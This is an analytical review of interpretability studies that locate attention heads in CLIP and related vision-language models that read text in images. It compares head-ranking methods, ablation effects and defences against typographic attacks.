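The selected heads beat all 20 random sets in every model, which gives each model a rank p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. In ViT-bigG/14 the margin was only 0.2 points. The random sets didn't match the selection layer by layer, but the mismatch is probably modest because the selection applies its threshold within each layer.

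The two groups differ more clearly in their effect on ordinary pictures. Suppressing random late heads lowered scores by between 3.9 and 11.6 points on average, and one set lowered them by 62. Suppressing the selected heads lowered them by at most 3.3. Most late heads evidently matter for recognising objects, and the selected ones matter much less.

Liu and colleagues argue that the single head is the right unit for this analysis, and they test this with a dictionary of the same capacity that isn't divided by head. They assign each feature in this dictionary to the head that contributes most to it. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking of heads and the effect of suppressing the heads one at a time.

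| Ranking method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Text attribution, divided dictionary | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text attribution, undivided dictionary | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Text attribution, no dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Clarity, divided dictionary | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity, undivided dictionary | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Dividing the dictionary makes no difference to text attribution, and one can rank the heads slightly better without any dictionary. The undivided dictionary also reconstructs the layer's output more accurately. Only the clarity method needs the division, because each feature of the undivided dictionary mixes many heads, so it makes little sense to credit the feature's exemplars to one head. So the transcoder isn't necessary for locating the heads if one can add text to pictures, but it is useful for seeing what they respond to.

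### Selectivity, content and use

The evidence for selectivity is good, but the heads seem to respond to the look of writing rather than to words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the printed words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads by text attribution hardly changed in the ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and stayed similar in the ViT-H/14 (0.79). Strips without writing gave a much less useful ranking in the ViT-H/14, but in the ViT-B/16 the ranking from even a blank strip predicted the effect of suppressing heads about as well as the ranking from real words. Some of that model's "reading" heads may therefore respond to borders in general.

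There is less evidence that these heads pass on the content of the text. When the researchers added 100 different words to pictures, many features specialised in particular words. In the last layer of the ViT-B/16, 69% of the features that responded to text had the same word on at least half of their top ten pictures. The heads therefore pass on differences between words. Without the check on "goose" described earlier, we can't tell whether they write a word's meaning into the joint space or only its shape.

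The best evidence that CLIP uses these heads to read text is a result that Hufe and colleagues present as a drawback. They tested their altered models on IIIT5K, a set of pictures of single words, where CLIP has to choose the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, the ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, while its ImageNet-100 accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. We would expect this pattern if the heads read text, but not necessarily if altering them were a general defence against confusing pictures. The ViT-H lost only 12.2 points, and the altered ViT-L still chose the right word about a third of the time, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the words. Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss of reading accuracy for their own selections.

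None of this shows that the heads only read text. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) selected heads that output the right word when models such as Qwen3-VL transcribe text in a picture. Removing the top 10% of heads destroyed this ability. Yet when they made the same heads attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers". Although the heads were found through a reading task, they put many kinds of image content into words.

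Those heads are in the language model, not the image encoder, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. But the same mistake is possible in CLIP, because both teams used pictures with added text to choose heads and checked for side effects mostly on everyday objects. On a dataset of aircraft types, the altered ViT-L lost 1.7 points. That could be because the heads do something else, or because aircraft carry useful writing, such as airline names. Repeating the test with the writing covered would help distinguish these explanations.

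The result on use also covers only the class token. Multimodal models usually pass the patch tokens to a language model, and these tokens keep their information about text. Liu and colleagues adapted their method to the image encoders of three such model families. It improved answers about pictures with misleading text by around one to three points in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, but had no clear effect in InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3, applying the method to a random set of heads worked as well except on the hardest questions.

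### Different methods, different heads

The methods only partly agree on which heads read text. L6H5, the top head for *Dyslexify* in the ViT-B, could not appear in Liu and colleagues' selection because they examined only the last fifth of the layers. L6H5 may collect the word early, with later heads adding to it, or the two methods may have found separate routes. Suppressing both selections together would distinguish these possibilities, because separate routes should make the combined gain clearly larger than the gain from either alone.

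TextSpan and the transcoder give different results for L23H13 in the ViT-L/14. In the transcoder analysis, it is a prime example of a head that reads text, but its TextSpan list has a museum, a digital collage, a dramatic portrait, magazine clippings and documentary photography. The two results may be compatible, since museums and magazine clippings often include writing, but the list alone doesn't suggest that the head reads text. Chance in training the transcoder doesn't seem to explain the difference, at least in the ViT-B/16, where retraining with two other random seeds left the selected heads unchanged.

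Heads between the extremes are the least understood. Liu and colleagues leave them unassigned, which is more careful than sorting every head into "reads text" or "sees objects". But they set their threshold relative to each layer, so it will usually select a few heads even in a layer where none reads text, and leave some out in a layer where most do. In the ViT-H/14, fewer than half of the heads in the top quarter by individual effect were also in the top quarter by clarity. Some of the unassigned heads therefore matter for typographic attacks, and they may combine reading with other functions. Removing them along with the selected heads, and testing the model on IIIT5K as well as on objects, would show how much of CLIP's remaining ability to read depends on them.
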